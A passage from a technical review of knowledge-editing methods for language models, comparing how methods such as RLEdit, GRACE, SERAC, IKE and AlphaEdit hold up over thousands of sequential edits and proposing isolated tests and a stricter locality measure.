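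| Without lifelong normalization | 39.13 | 38.18 | 41.61 |

The scores in the last result are almost exactly those of the unedited model, although Ma and colleagues describe the result as a collapse. The edits failed, but the model was otherwise unharmed. In a related test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the normalization made the updates shrink until they had too little effect. On GPT-J, removing it made successive updates far from orthogonal. The ablation shows that StableEdit as designed depends on the normalization, but a version without it might do better with a step size retuned for raw gradients.

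The number of facts inserted per update also seems to matter. Ma and colleagues inserted 100 facts at a time, so 20,000 edits took only 200 updates, and RLEdit reached 91.1% efficacy on zsRE with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues inserted one fact at a time on the same model and dataset, and RLEdit fell from 93.8% after 300 edits to zero after 6,000.

### Edits stored outside the weights

GRACE, SERAC and IKE keep the whole original model and store the edits elsewhere. Liu and colleagues compared these and other external methods after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. MEMOIR, which sends each edit to a small part of an added memory, was also in the test:

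| Method | Success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
| SERAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 |
| WISE | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| MEMOIR | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 |
| AlphaEdit, batch-equivalent | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 |

GRACE gave the new answer for every edit and left unrelated answers unchanged, but its edits worked for fewer than one in seven rewordings. WISE had the lowest locality, so its added memory apparently changed some unrelated answers. IKE depends on the model's ability to use examples in its prompt, and its success rate was only 61.0% on GPT2-XL. IKE was also the slowest and used the most memory.

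Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern for GRACE after 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, with 90.7% efficacy, 87.2% locality and only 0.09% generalization. The generalization figure is suspiciously low, because the unedited model already preferred the new answer on 10.6% of reworded prompts, and GRACE should leave the model unchanged wherever an edit doesn't apply. The two results may have been scored differently, or the 0.09 may be a fraction, meaning 9%. Either way, few edits carried over to reworded prompts.

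### Stable scores and weak edits

GRACE's edits rarely work beyond their exact prompt, as the QAEdit results showed, so they are unlikely to interfere with one another in a long sequence. An isolated test with reworded questions would reveal this failure to generalize without requiring 10,000 edits.

The batch-equivalent method's generalization on Qwen3-8B fell by only about five points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, but the model already failed on almost half of the rewordings at 1,000. Testing the same facts in isolation would show how many of those failures occur even after a single edit.

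Isolated tests can also explain failures. SERAC scored zero on all three models that Liu and colleagues tested, although Chen and colleagues had found it among the most robust methods for sequential edits. If SERAC also fails on a single edit in Liu and colleagues' setup, the length of the sequence didn't cause the failure. AlphaEdit reached only 45.3% efficacy on Gemma-2-2B after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalization step in Gemma-2 that rescales the edited layer's output. That step would affect even the first edit, so applying each fact to a fresh model would test their explanation.

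Isolated tests of methods with lifelong normalization need some care, because the mean over a single fact is that fact's own value, and subtracting it leaves nothing to edit with. A useful isolated test would run the warm-up once, save the weights and statistics, and restore them before editing each fact.

A sequential test still has to show what happens as edits accumulate, and its locality score should compare the final model with the original. Chen and colleagues define locality this way, but Ma and colleagues define it as agreement with the model just before the latest update, which can hide slow drift. If each update changed 0.1% of unrelated answers, each comparison with the previous model would show 99.9% agreement, yet after 1,000 updates about 63% of the answers would have changed at least once.
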